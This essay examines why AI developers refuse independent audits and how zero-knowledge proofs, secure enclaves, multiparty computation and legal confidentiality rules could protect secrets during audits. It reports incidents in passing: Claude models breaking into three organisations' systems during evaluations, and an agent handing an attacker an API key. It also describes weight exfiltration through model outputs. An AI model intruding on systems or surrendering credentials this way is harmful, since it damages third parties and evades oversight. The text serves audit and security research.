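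Milgrom's result holds only if the buyer can detect that the seller is withholding something. In a second version of the game, the buyer can take in only a limited number of facts, and the seller reports the most favourable ones. This version is closer to a product launch at which a developer presents its best benchmark scores. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) write in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* that unravelling is "frequently incomplete" in practice, and that AI suppliers can promote good benchmark results while under-reporting safety risks.

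They also ran an experiment in which people decided over ten rounds whether to delegate tasks to AI systems, some of which were poor. When participants had no information about quality, they used the systems too little if few were poor and too much if many were. Showing them each system's accuracy helped them avoid the poor ones. This suggests that ordinary users do not assume the worst when information is missing. The experiment is weaker evidence about refusals, because the researchers, not the suppliers, decided what to reveal. A regulator or a large corporate customer may also be more suspicious than a participant in a simulated market.

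If outsiders are too trusting, a developer loses little by refusing an audit. Fear of embarrassment can then be a real obstacle, because a company with bad results does better by saying nothing.

### Three tests of a refusal

The models cannot tell anyone how large each cost is for a particular company, but the company's behaviour gives some evidence.

If secrecy is the real obstacle, a developer that refused an audit should accept it once someone offers a credible guarantee against leaks and leaves the other terms unchanged. If the guarantee comes with a longer audit or a narrower set of questions, the developer's answer is less informative, because the developer might be responding to those changes.

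A regulator could also offer to accept less access to a model in exchange for more queries or computing power. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested whether auditors could make up for less access this way. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied what each one received. Queries and computing power mattered more than access for measuring whether a model treated two groups equally. Access to the internals was decisive for detecting whether a developer had substituted a false answer for the model's real one. The first layer of internal access was crucial for detecting lies by language models, and extra queries and computing power helped modestly.

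In a fairness audit, the regulator could give up access to the model's internals in return for more queries. A developer worried about leaking its weights should prefer this trade, while one worried about the findings would have little reason to, because the audit would be about as likely to expose a problem. The test is imperfect because queries can leak secrets too. Goyal and colleagues note that people can use them to extract training data or to train a competing model on the answers, so a developer that refuses unlimited queries might really be protecting its secrets.

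The same kind of offer can test whether a developer is refusing because of liability. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested safe harbours, which shield companies from some legal consequences of what they report. If a developer refused an audit with a guarantee of secrecy but accepted the same audit with a safe harbour, the obstacle would be liability rather than secrecy.

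**Is the withheld material useful to rivals or attackers?** A developer protecting its secrets should withhold what a competitor or an attacker could use, and release what is merely embarrassing. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that details of how a company uses its own models could reveal its working methods to competitors, and that details of its safeguards could help an attacker evade them. The bare fact that a model failed a safety test would usually help either much less. Some documents contain both kinds of material. If an incident report explains how someone defeated a filter, the company could remove the method and still say that the filter failed.

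The terms of access may not show whether a developer's motive is secrecy, as in the investigation into how OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face. According to Goyal and colleagues, three outside researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. That right covers embarrassing facts as well as trade secrets, so what OpenAI actually removed would be better evidence of its motive. The researchers also could not query the main model involved. Fear of leaks explains this less well, since a few supervised queries on the premises would have exposed little, but OpenAI may have had safety reasons for keeping the model out of use.

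**Does the developer already share the material under contract?** If a company gives the same files to suppliers or contractors, it has already accepted some risk of a leak. This does not prove that the risk is small, because the contract may be worth far more to the company than an audit. The best comparison is a contract worth about as much to the company as the audit, with similar security and about as many people seeing the files. A developer that shares its files on those terms but refuses an auditor is probably worried about what the auditor would have to report, since a supplier normally promises to keep what it learns private.

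## What an audit could leak and what technical protection covers

A developer that cites confidentiality can point to a real leak. In February 2023 Meta shared its language model LLaMA with outside researchers it had approved, and the complete model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. A company cannot undo such a leak. Anyone with a copy can remove the safety training, and rivals get the result of an expensive training run for free.

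Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) use LLaMA as one of their examples in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They wrote it for a taskforce of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. The taskforce consulted 39 experts, including some from frontier developers, and Google supported the project. Hurel et al. argue that security worries may do much to hold back outside evaluation, because there is no agreed way to give access safely and developers respond by restricting it. This is a reason to take the secrecy objection seriously. But the taskforce did not compare secrecy with other reasons for refusing access, and it acknowledges that some of the threats are hypothetical and that many of its examples did not involve evaluators.

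### What could get out

Weights are most at risk when an evaluator holds a copy or can read them directly. Stealing them is harder for someone who can only get text out of the model. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues consider an attacker who sends out pieces of the weights in place of the model's normal replies. Anthropic limits how much data can leave its servers, which slows such a theft because weights take up far more space than text. But a company's servers can produce about a terabyte of text a day, and the company cannot easily restrict that without cutting off customers. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 400 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes, so an attacker using all of that output could send out the whole model in about five hours. An audit that produced one gigabyte of text could leak at most half a percent of it.

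A rival may not need the weights if it learns how the company made them. Hurel and colleagues call this capability reconstruction, in which they include knowledge of training methods, data preparation and safety techniques. Their example is an insider, a former Google employee whom US prosecutors accused of stealing information about the company's AI data centres. Hurel and colleagues give no case of an evaluator's staff taking training methods to a competitor, but it could happen, since an evaluator's employee who later joins a rival will remember what they saw. Encryption cannot prevent that, so protection has to come from showing each person less and from contracts that restrict what they do next.

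Distillation is copying a model by training another one on its answers. In 2025, OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this to OpenAI's models. Any customer can try this, so an audit adds risk mainly when evaluators see things customers don't, such as an unreleased model, the probabilities a model assigns to each word, or the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

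Training sets can also contain personal data. Researchers have recovered some of GPT-2's training text just by querying the model, and an auditor with access to the training data could read such text directly. A company may also have promised the people or businesses that supplied the data not to share it, which could limit an auditor's access even if the company wanted to grant it.

If an audit leaks access to dangerous capabilities, the harm falls on people other than the developer. An evaluator may discover a working way around a model's safeguards, or hold a login for a version that has none. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models that reached the internet during tests and broke into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic was running the models without their cybersecurity safeguards, and its *Improving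 our alignment and security efforts* attributes their internet access to a misconfigured third-party test environment. No company secret leaked, but the incidents give developers a good reason to care where and how outsiders run their models.

The taskforce rated how much each kind of access would contribute to each risk. The table gives a selection of its ratings.

| Access | Model theft | Learning how to rebuild the model | Getting around safeguards | Accidental exposure |
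|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Reading weights and activations | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Changing weights or activations | Medium | Not rated | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not rated | High | Low | High |
| Test data and results | Not rated | Medium | Medium | High |

Hurel and colleagues call these ratings indicative. They rate the ability to change a model as the most dangerous overall, because someone could use it to plant hidden behaviour that would affect every later user. An auditor who needs to fine-tune a model can work on a separate copy, so this risk is easier to contain than the loss of the weights.

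### METR's rules and its two security incidents

METR (2026) describes how it protects companies' information. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Staff can reach most systems only from approved devices, and only the researchers testing an unreleased model can see its outputs. They use a codename such as "playful-panda" for the model even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. New staff practise handling awkward questions in mock conversations. METR also warns staff about less obvious slips, such as naming a company in a calendar entry that appears on a meeting-room screen, or confirming that METR does *not* have access to something.

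Later that year METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, a researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The app that controlled them was supposed to require a Google login, but a flaw silently turned the login off and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server, asked one of the agents for the key to METR's account with an AI developer, and received it. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of queries to public models. METR was slow to notice because its own tests use so many queries, and because the developer had given it the credits for free, so it had no bill to monitor.

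In May, METR learned from a tip that hackers were targeting it, possibly to get access to frontier models. The hackers scanned its public systems with AI agents and tried to trick staff into giving up their passwords. At about the same time, METR had accidentally left open a way to query one of its databases. The database was supposed to contain only results from public models, but it also held some material from sensitive ones. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. The hackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the flaw or read any private data.

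METR's internal separation worked in March, when the stolen key gave access only to public models because the researcher had no access to anything more sensitive. The same kind of separation failed in May, and METR seems to have been lucky. METR made these findings itself, though an outside security firm confirmed those about the March theft. METR has since hired a security lead and moved its public applications onto separate systems.

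The incidents show that a leak through an evaluator is a realistic worry, even when the evaluator has detailed rules. They are weaker evidence for refusing audits altogether. The material within reach in May was model outputs, and METR says that attackers accessed no information in its most sensitive category, which includes training methods and release dates. Developers also accept similar risks from suppliers. Hurel and colleagues recount a Business Insider report that a contractor had left public a folder of guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's models.

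### Evaluators have secrets too

An evaluator also has reasons to keep its test from the developer. Suppose a test has 500 questions and a model can answer 200 of them. If the developer sees the questions, it can train the model on the answers and raise the score to nearly 500 without making the model much better at anything else. On a test for dangerous knowledge, the developer would want a low score, so it could train the model to fail those questions. Either way, the test would no longer measure what the evaluator intended.

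Ordinary black-box testing exposes the evaluator's questions to the developer, because the evaluator has to send them to the developer's servers. The developer can promise not to keep them, but the evaluator can't easily check. A government may be unable to send its questions at all if they contain classified information about weapons.

Zero-knowledge proofs, secure enclaves and secure multiparty computation differ in how well they hide the model from the evaluator and the test from the developer, and in whom the two sides have to trust.

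### Proving a test result without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that its secret model produced certain answers. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, proposed using such proofs to back up published test scores. An audit could work like this:

1. The developer publishes a commitment, which is a short fingerprint of the model's weights. Changing the weights later would change the fingerprint.
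2. The auditor supplies the test questions and the scoring rule.
3. The developer runs the model on the questions and produces a proof for each answer.
4. The auditor checks the proofs against the fingerprint, without ever having the weights, and calculates the score.

The developer proves that it knows weights W that match the published fingerprint C and satisfy F(W, xᵢ) = yᵢ for every question xᵢ and its answer yᵢ, where F is the calculation the model performs. The proof reveals nothing else about W.

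Someone can check a long calculation without repeating it. Suppose a person claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, A and B, gives a third table, C, and that each table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Repeating the multiplication in the usual way takes a billion small multiplications. The checker can instead pick a random list of 1,000 numbers, r, and compare A × (B × r) with C × r, which takes only three million. If C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ, because the person making the claim could not know r in advance. Proofs for AI models use more elaborate random checks and also hide the numbers involved.

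The auditor has to trust that the cryptography is sound and that the software implements it correctly, but it does not have to trust the developer or a chip manufacturer. The main weakness for an audit is that the developer sees the questions in step 2, because it needs them to run the model. The proof protects the model but not the test, so the auditor would need new questions each time.

These proofs worked only for much smaller models until November, when Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a prototype called FlashProve. Anthropic built it with researchers at several universities and the cryptography company StarkWare, and suggests that it could help check compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. According to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026), the team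 tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). FlashProve handled about 110 tokens per second on one high-end graphics processor (GPU). The proof for a 1,024-token request was about 19 megabytes, and checking it took about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor.

Making the proof took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load. That is too much to do for every conversation with a popular chatbot, but may be fine for an audit. A test with 1,000 questions of 1,024 tokens each would take about 2.6 hours on one GPU, and checking the proofs one at a time would take another 4.7 hours. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that the developer also needs about 39 minutes to prepare the fingerprint, which then covers about 16 million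 requests.

Auditors are limited mainly by what FlashProve can check. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, points out that each proof covers at most 1,024 tokens and by default checks only one of them, the model's most probable next token. This is enough for a multiple-choice question, where the answer is a single letter. But many tests of dangerous capabilities give a model tools and a long task, and can run to far more than 1,024 tokens. FlashProve's optional mode checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard.

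Solberg's own system, Sable, covers complete replies in sequences of up to 16,384 tokens, but the models are smaller, at about 30 billion parameters. It takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. At that rate, the 1,000-question test would cost about $16. Sable does not fully hide the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak them, so Sable is meant for models whose weights are already public.

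Both systems also have to replace the model's usual arithmetic. AI models normally calculate with rounded decimals, and the rounding can vary with the hardware and the number of requests being handled. A proof requires a calculation that always gives the same result, so FlashProve and Sable use a version of the model that works in whole numbers. Solberg found that Sable's version chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. FlashProve's version differed from the original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Unless the company gives customers the whole-number version, the auditor has tested a model that is similar but not identical to the one customers use.

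*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid this by leaving the model's normal arithmetic alone and checking random pieces of the calculation. If half of the pieces are wrong, ten random checks will miss the problem once in 1,024 tries. Song's default is 315 checks, because a dishonest company could keep trying until it got lucky. But the default settings give no guarantee against a company that skips slightly less than half of the calculation. Lowering the threshold from half to a tenth would take 2,073 checks and make the proof 6.6 times as much work. Song's largest full demonstration used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

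Proofs about how a company trained a model are at an earlier stage. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports results for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, using artificial inputs. Auditors cannot yet use such proofs to confirm that a frontier model's training data excluded certain material.

### Running the audit inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave can hide both the model and the test, because even the owner of the computer cannot look inside while it runs. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a system for AI audits that works in these steps:

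1. The auditor and a regulator agree on a test, including the questions and the code that runs it.
2. The enclave starts up and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the software inside the enclave and the key.
3. The developer and the auditor each check the attestation. The developer then encrypts the model with the enclave's key, and the auditor does the same with the test.
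4. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and produces a single overall result.
5. The chip signs a second statement linking the result to fingerprints of the model and the test. The enclave publishes it in a public log.

A customer can later use the model inside another enclave, which checks that the model's fingerprint matches the one in the log. This guards against a company passing an audit with one model and selling another.

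Publishing only an overall result also limits what a dishonest auditor could steal. A test with 1,000 questions has 1,001 possible scores, so even test code secretly designed to copy the weights could leak only about 10 bits per run. A 400-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per weight contains 1.6 trillion bits. Personal data needs more care, because a single yes or no can reveal whether someone's medical record is in a training set.

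Both sides have to trust the company that makes the enclave, which in this prototype was Amazon. Song objects that this moves trust to the vendor's secret keys, its built-in software and the chip's resistance to physical attacks. Researchers have broken into enclaves, for instance by measuring small physical effects of the calculations inside. Running the same audit on enclaves from three manufacturers would make a false result harder to produce, because an attacker would have to fool all three. But it would make a leak more likely, because an attacker who wanted the weights would need to break into only one of them.

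Schnabl and colleagues tested their system on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which they compressed to fit. Running it cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without an enclave, and $0.12 on an ordinary GPU. The enclave was about twice as expensive as a normal processor and 48 times as expensive as a GPU. The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, which matches the ratio between the normal processor and the GPU. The system was also slow, at less than two tokens per second.

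Most of this cost comes from using a normal processor instead of a GPU. Newer GPUs have their own enclaves, which the team expected to cut the cost to perhaps five times that of an unprotected GPU. In 2025, a single enclave could not yet combine several GPUs, which ruled out the largest models.

Even the slow version is cheap for an audit. The 1,000-question test described above would cost about $59 in the enclave, and a bill 1,000 times as large would still be well below the $300,000 minimum that Brundage and colleagues give for their lightest audit. The main difficulties are the size of frontier models and the work of getting them to run inside an enclave. The prototype would also take more than six days to finish the test.

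OpenMined's trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute was smaller still. It used GPT-2, whose largest version has 1.5 billion parameters, less than 1% of the size of Llama 4 Maverick. Because the model and the questions were public, neither side put a real secret at risk. The trial showed that a developer and a government institute could carry out the steps together, but not whether Anthropic would put an unreleased model into an enclave or the institute would put in a classified test. Schnabl and colleagues also criticised OpenMined's earlier enclave work from 2023 as hard to reproduce and to apply more generally.

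### Calculating with divided secrets

Secure multiparty computation protects both sides without a special chip. It splits each secret number into random-looking parts, and each side's computer works on its own parts.

In this small example, every sum is replaced by its remainder after division by 101. The developer's secret weight is 7 and the auditor's secret input is 5. The developer splits 7 into 60 and 48, which add up to 108 and leave 7. The auditor splits 5 into 90 and 16, which add up to 106 and leave 5. The first computer receives 60 and 90 and adds them to get 150, which leaves 49. The second receives 48 and 16 and gets 64. Together, 49 and 64 make 113, which leaves 12. The two computers have added 7 and 5, although neither has seen both parts of either number.

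Multiplication is harder, because the computers have to combine parts that neither is allowed to see together. They can do this by exchanging disguised numbers, but a language model needs billions of multiplications for every token, so they have to exchange a lot of data. Both sides must also trust whoever runs the two computers not to recombine the parts. In the simplest versions, they must also trust each other to follow the procedure. The method does not by itself show which model the developer supplied, so the auditor still needs a fingerprint to check it against.

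Most existing tools for checking which model a company ran rely on cryptographic methods such as zero-knowledge proofs. In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) argue that methods designed to keep data private can provide this check with little extra computation. With multiparty computation, an auditor can also run a secret test without handing over the questions.

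### What evaluators and developers use now

For now, developers and evaluators mostly rely on ordinary security. Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard for giving outsiders access to frontier models as of May 2026. They cite earlier research showing that some companies were fairly open, while others gave almost no access to unreleased models.

Their recommended protections combine technology, working procedures and contracts. Against model theft, for instance, they suggest using enclaves, reviewing what evaluators do in each session and requiring them to destroy data afterwards. They do not mention zero-knowledge proofs or multiparty computation in their list. Many of the items are much simpler, such as logins that expire automatically and alerts for unusual activity. These could have limited METR's March incident, in which a thief used one stolen key for three weeks.

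A developer whose main worry is an evaluator's carelessness can keep the model on its own servers and let the evaluator run tests there, without waiting for better cryptography. The developer would then see the tests, so this arrangement suits evaluators who have little need to keep them secret.

### What the methods can and cannot protect

The table compares what auditors ask for with what each method could do. Where no one has tried a method on frontier-sized models, the entry describes what the method could do in principle.

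| What auditors want | Zero-knowledge proof | Secure enclave | Multiparty computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hides them; tested with 400 billion parameters | Hides them if the chip is secure; tested with 8 billion | Hides them if nobody puts the parts back together |
| Activations | Could prove the result of an agreed analysis | Could run an agreed analysis | Could run an agreed analysis, slowly |
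| Training data | Early tests with up to 1.5 billion parameters | Could run agreed searches | Could run agreed searches, slowly |
| Test sets | Developer sees them | Hides them from the developer | Hides them from the developer |
| Incident logs | Could show that nobody has changed them | Could count or search entries | Could count or search entries |
| Internal decisions | No useful protection | No useful protection | No useful protection |
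| Interviews | No useful protection | No useful protection | No useful protection |

Technical protection for weights works well when the auditor knows exactly what to ask. It helps less with open-ended research, in which an auditor looks at a model's activations, notices something strange and decides what to try next. The developer would have to approve each new analysis or let the auditor see more.

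Technical protection only partly covers incident logs. A fingerprint published in January can show in June that nobody has rewritten the log since, and an enclave can count how many incidents involved a particular model. Neither can reveal an incident that an employee never wrote down, or a serious failure that someone described as minor. To find those, an auditor would have to compare the log with emails and ask the people who were there.

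Cryptography cannot replace reading meeting minutes to find out why managers approved a release. Interviews are even harder to protect, because the interviewer has to hear each answer to know what to ask next. A company can limit who reads its records or require auditors to read them on its premises, but an outsider still has to understand them. These are also the records that a plaintiff or a journalist would most like to see.

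## How regulators already handle company secrets

Regulators have read companies' internal documents for decades, under rules that forbid passing them on. Bank examiners see loan files, drug regulators see manufacturing processes, and the US Environmental Protection Agency sees the formulas of chemicals that are not yet on sale. If those rules work, fear of leaks is a weaker reason for an AI developer to refuse a regulator access, at least to documents.

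### One document's path through a regulator

US chemical law sets out an unusually detailed procedure. Suppose a company sells a chemical and has to report its exact structure to EPA. Under section 14 of the Toxic Substances Control Act, in the U.S. Code, the report goes through these stages:

1. **Claim.** The company asks for secrecy when it submits the report. It must state that it has protected the information, that no other federal law requires publication, that release would probably cause substantial competitive harm, and that rivals could not readily discover the secret by reverse engineering.
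2. **Justification.** The company supports the claim, and one of its officials certifies that the statements are true. It also supplies a generic name for EPA to publish in place of the real one.
3. **Review.** EPA has 90 days to approve or deny the claim. If EPA misses the deadline, the information stays protected.
4. **Storage.** Federal employees can see the report if their duties require it. Contractors can see it if they need it for their work, on conditions that EPA sets. State agencies must first agree to comparable safeguards.
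5. **Public request.** If a journalist asks for the report, EPA must review the claim and have the company justify it again.
6. **Challenge.** EPA normally gives the company 30 days' notice before releasing anything. The company can sue in that time, and EPA usually has to wait for the ruling.
7. **Leak.** A person with authorised access who wilfully discloses the report to someone not entitled to it faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both.

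Elsewhere in government, companies must be more alert to protect their secrets. NAVSEA's *General Guidance on Protecting Sensitive Information under Exemption 4*, from the US Navy's ship-systems command, tells suppliers to mark sensitive documents in advance. The command notifies a supplier when someone requests a marked document, and treats silence as consent to release it. The Commerce Department would receive AI reviewers' reports under the FRONTIER Act. In 2009, its *Disclosure of Government Information* rules in the Code of Federal Regulations gave a company seven working days before release if the department rejected its objections.

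### The law behind the procedure

Anyone can ask a federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act. Exemption 4 of the act lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. For decades, many courts also required evidence that publication would probably cause the company substantial competitive harm.

The Supreme Court's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) ended that test. A South Dakota newspaper had asked how much each participating shop took in food stamps from 2005 to 2010. Shops kept these figures private, and the government had long promised to keep them private too. The Court ruled that these two facts together were enough to make the figures confidential. It did not decide whether information would qualify without such a promise.

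Later rulings have limited the effect. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4*, a guide to the case law, cites several decisions holding that information is not confidential if the agency said beforehand that it would publish it. Some courts also require agencies to show that release would foreseeably harm the company's business, which brings back part of the old test. A court in northern California disagreed, reasoning that the loss of privacy is enough harm by itself. An agency could probably refuse a newspaper's request for an AI developer's incident log if it had promised in advance to keep the log private.

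Exemption 4 allows an agency to withhold information but does not forbid release. The Trade Secrets Act, in the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of confidential information generally* (2021), forbids federal employees to reveal a company's trade secrets, processes, "style of work" or finances without legal authority. An employee who does so faces a fine or up to a year in prison, and loses their job. A company cannot sue under the act, because it is a criminal law. But according to the Department of Justice's *Reverse FOIA*, the company can challenge a planned release under general administrative law by arguing that the release would break the act. The company must then prove that the information deserves protection.

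Few such cases are prosecuted. TRAC's *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, from a data centre at Syracuse University, lists two in the 2026 fiscal year. That could mean officials rarely leak or that prosecutors rarely catch them. The act mainly covers government staff, so it would not normally apply to a private evaluator such as METR. The chemical law's penalty does cover contractors, and an AI audit law could copy it.

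*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned what a regulator may do with secrets it already holds. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data for its pesticides. Congress had allowed EPA to publish such data and to use it when judging competitors' applications. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may owe compensation if it destroys their value. The answer depended on the rules in force when Monsanto submitted the data:

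- Before October 22, 1972, the law promised no secrecy, so Monsanto had no claim.
- From then until September 30, 1978, the law guaranteed secrecy for data that companies marked as trade secrets. Disclosing this data could require compensation.
- After that, the law said openly that EPA could disclose the data. Monsanto accepted those terms when it applied to sell a pesticide.

An AI law that specifies from the start what the regulator may publish is much easier to defend than one that guarantees secrecy and later withdraws it.

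### Banks, drugs and chemicals

The table compares three kinds of regulation that depend on companies' secrets.

| | Bank examination | Drug approval | Chemical notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the regulator sees | Internal records, loan files and staff | Composition, manufacturing process and trial results | Chemical identity, uses and safety studies |
| What the public sees | Little beyond formal enforcement orders | The decision and edited reviews | Safety studies, often with a generic chemical name |
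| When the regulator checks secrecy claims | Rarely needs to, as the whole report is secret | Mostly when it prepares files for release | Soon after submission, for most chemical identities and a quarter of other submissions |

Bank examination is the most secretive of the three, and the closest to embedded evaluation. At the largest US banks, some examiners work on the premises all year. Even the bank cannot publish the examiners' report. An examiner who reveals borrowers' names or loan collateral without permission commits a crime. Banks can also show examiners privileged legal documents and still claim the privilege against anyone else, a rule that would appeal to a developer worried about lawsuits.

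The drawback of this secrecy is that outsiders cannot tell whether a bank is fixing its problems. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's later review. Depositors could not see these findings. Examiners had the access they needed, but neither they nor the bank acted on the findings in time.

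Drug regulators separate how a company makes a product from how well the product works, though companies and researchers still fight over trial data. A 1983 ruling involving the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) limited "trade secret" under the Freedom of Information Act to things such as formulas and processes used to make a product. In 2001 a court applied that definition to airbags and ruled that their features and performance were not trade secrets. By the same reasoning, a developer's training method could be a trade secret, but a model's score on a safety test probably would not be. The score might still qualify as confidential commercial information, a broader category.

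The FDA accepts "drug master files", in which an ingredient supplier describes its manufacturing process to the regulator without showing it to the drug company it supplies. An AI regulator could accept similar files when a developer's safety claims depend on a supplier's secrets.

Under US chemical law, companies cannot keep health and safety studies secret once a chemical is on sale, except for parts that reveal a manufacturing process or the proportions of a mixture. The EPA must also disclose a valid secret if people or the environment would otherwise face an unreasonable risk.

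Until 2016, chemical companies often had to justify a secrecy claim only if someone asked for the document. EPA tried to change this in 1994, but industry strongly opposed the proposal and the agency never finished it, according to *TSCA §14-Protection of Confidential Information*. In 2016, Congress required companies to justify most claims. Seven kinds of information remain exempt, including manufacturing processes, customer names and production volumes.

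The legal duty did not change practice at once. Schwarz and Denison (2018), of the Environmental Defense Fund, requested the public files on about 70 new chemicals and found a "pervasive failure" by EPA to make companies justify their claims. EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* (CBI is confidential business information) reports 10,693 final decisions on cases received by April 1, 2025. EPA approved 61%, denied 28% and partly approved the other 11%. These figures show that companies often claim more secrecy than they can justify, but not how many claims were dishonest, since a denial may only mean that a company explained itself badly.

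EPA was also slow, with another 7,364 cases still under review. Its total number of cases had grown by only 1,948 since its October 2024 figures, so thousands of those under review had probably been waiting for more than six months. EPA is supposed to review most new claims within 90 days, though some older chemicals had a later deadline.

The 2016 law also put a ten-year limit on most confidentiality claims that companies have to justify. These claims began to expire on June 22, 2026, according to EPA's *TSCA CBI Claim Expiration and Extension Requests* (2026). A company can ask for another ten years, but must show why it still needs secrecy. The law firm Steptoe's *EPA Prepares for TSCA CBI Sunset Amid Industry Concerns and Litigation* says EPA expects expiry to affect several thousand submissions by the end of 2027. AI models go out of date much faster than chemicals, so a similar rule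 for AI could use a much shorter limit.

### Secrecy rules in the AI laws

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires regulators to protect confidential information and to request only what is "strictly necessary" for their work. They must also secure the data and delete it when they no longer need it. In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, the lawyer Gauci argues that Article 78 favours companies, because a regulator has to defend its request while a company can claim a trade secret with little evidence. Gauci would give companies 30 days to justify a claim. If they failed, the regulator would see the material in a secure facility.

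This criticism is only partly convincing. Article 78 limits what regulators may request, but it doesn't give companies a right to refuse, and it also says that confidentiality must not hinder enforcement. Gauci gives no example of an AI developer using the article to block a regulator. EU judges rejected a similar tactic under data protection law in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). They ruled that a credit-scoring company could not refuse to explain an automated decision just by calling its method a trade secret, and that a court or regulator has to weigh the claim. Gauci is right, though, that a set procedure would settle such disputes faster than a lawsuit.

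California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act deal mostly with what developers publish. SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must keep the unredacted versions for at least five years, according to LexBlog. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It allows redactions on the same grounds and to comply with other laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Developers must describe and justify their redactions where possible.

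California gives stronger protection to the safety incident reports it receives. The public cannot obtain them under the state's public records law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Officials may still share them with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. Each extra recipient adds some risk of a leak, although Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act might protect the federal government's copies.

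While four states were considering bills with redaction rules, Hattingh (2025) argued in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, an article in the online magazine Lawfare, that such rules have two weaknesses. First, a company may redact information merely because it could argue that the information is a trade secret. Second, a real trade secret may also be what the public most needs to know. Hattingh imagines a new safety test that rivals could copy if they knew its basic idea. The developer could lawfully remove the whole description, and readers could not judge whether the test was any good.

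Hattingh first proposes a limit on trade secret redactions. A developer could not use trade secrecy to withhold information that the public needs in order to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks and how the developer manages them. Redactions for security reasons would still be possible, and the law could exempt model weights by name. The second proposal is a way to contest redactions:

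1. The developer sends its redactions and reasons to the state attorney general.
2. The attorney general checks them against the legal standard.
3. If the attorney general objects, the developer can respond and suggest another way to disclose the information.
4. The updated document goes to the public.

EPA's record supports the second proposal, since the agency rejected many claims once it checked them. Checking claims should also be manageable, because only a few companies build frontier models, while EPA received about 25,000 cases in nine years. The attorney general would need technical help to judge whether a test method has commercial value.

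The limit on redactions is harder on developers because it could force them to publish real secrets. Privacy technology could not help, since the limit is meant to inform the public. A confidential audit would reveal less of their confidential information, as the auditor could read the full document and report whether the redactions hide anything serious. But the public would have to trust the auditor.

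Hattingh wants states to act early because of *Monsanto*. If states let developers keep every trade secret for years, developers may later argue that the law led them to expect to keep those secrets. In 2002 a federal appeals court accepted a similar argument from Philip Morris, although nobody had explicitly promised to keep its cigarette ingredients secret.

### What developers already share under contract

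Developers already let other companies hold or inspect some of the things a regulator would ask for. Anthropic runs its models in data centres owned by Amazon and Google, which therefore hold the weights, although encryption and contracts limit what those companies can see. Investors study a developer's finances and plans before they buy a stake. Contractors who help train models see instructions that a rival would find useful.

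OpenAI has shared more of its secrets than most companies by giving Microsoft, its investor and cloud supplier but also a competitor, rights to its confidential research methods. Under terms the companies announced in October 2025, Microsoft kept those rights until 2030 or until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, whichever came first. OpenAI was evidently willing to let a competitor have its methods for a large enough return. The deal is weak evidence about audits, because Microsoft had invested billions of dollars and had its own reasons to prevent a leak.

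Security certifiers are a better comparison. They check a company against standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, examine samples of its records and promise to keep them confidential. The company accepts this because business customers ask for the certificate. But certifiers mainly look at security controls, and the company has a large say in which systems they examine. They don't usually ask why managers released a model or whether it could help someone build a weapon.

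### When regulators leak

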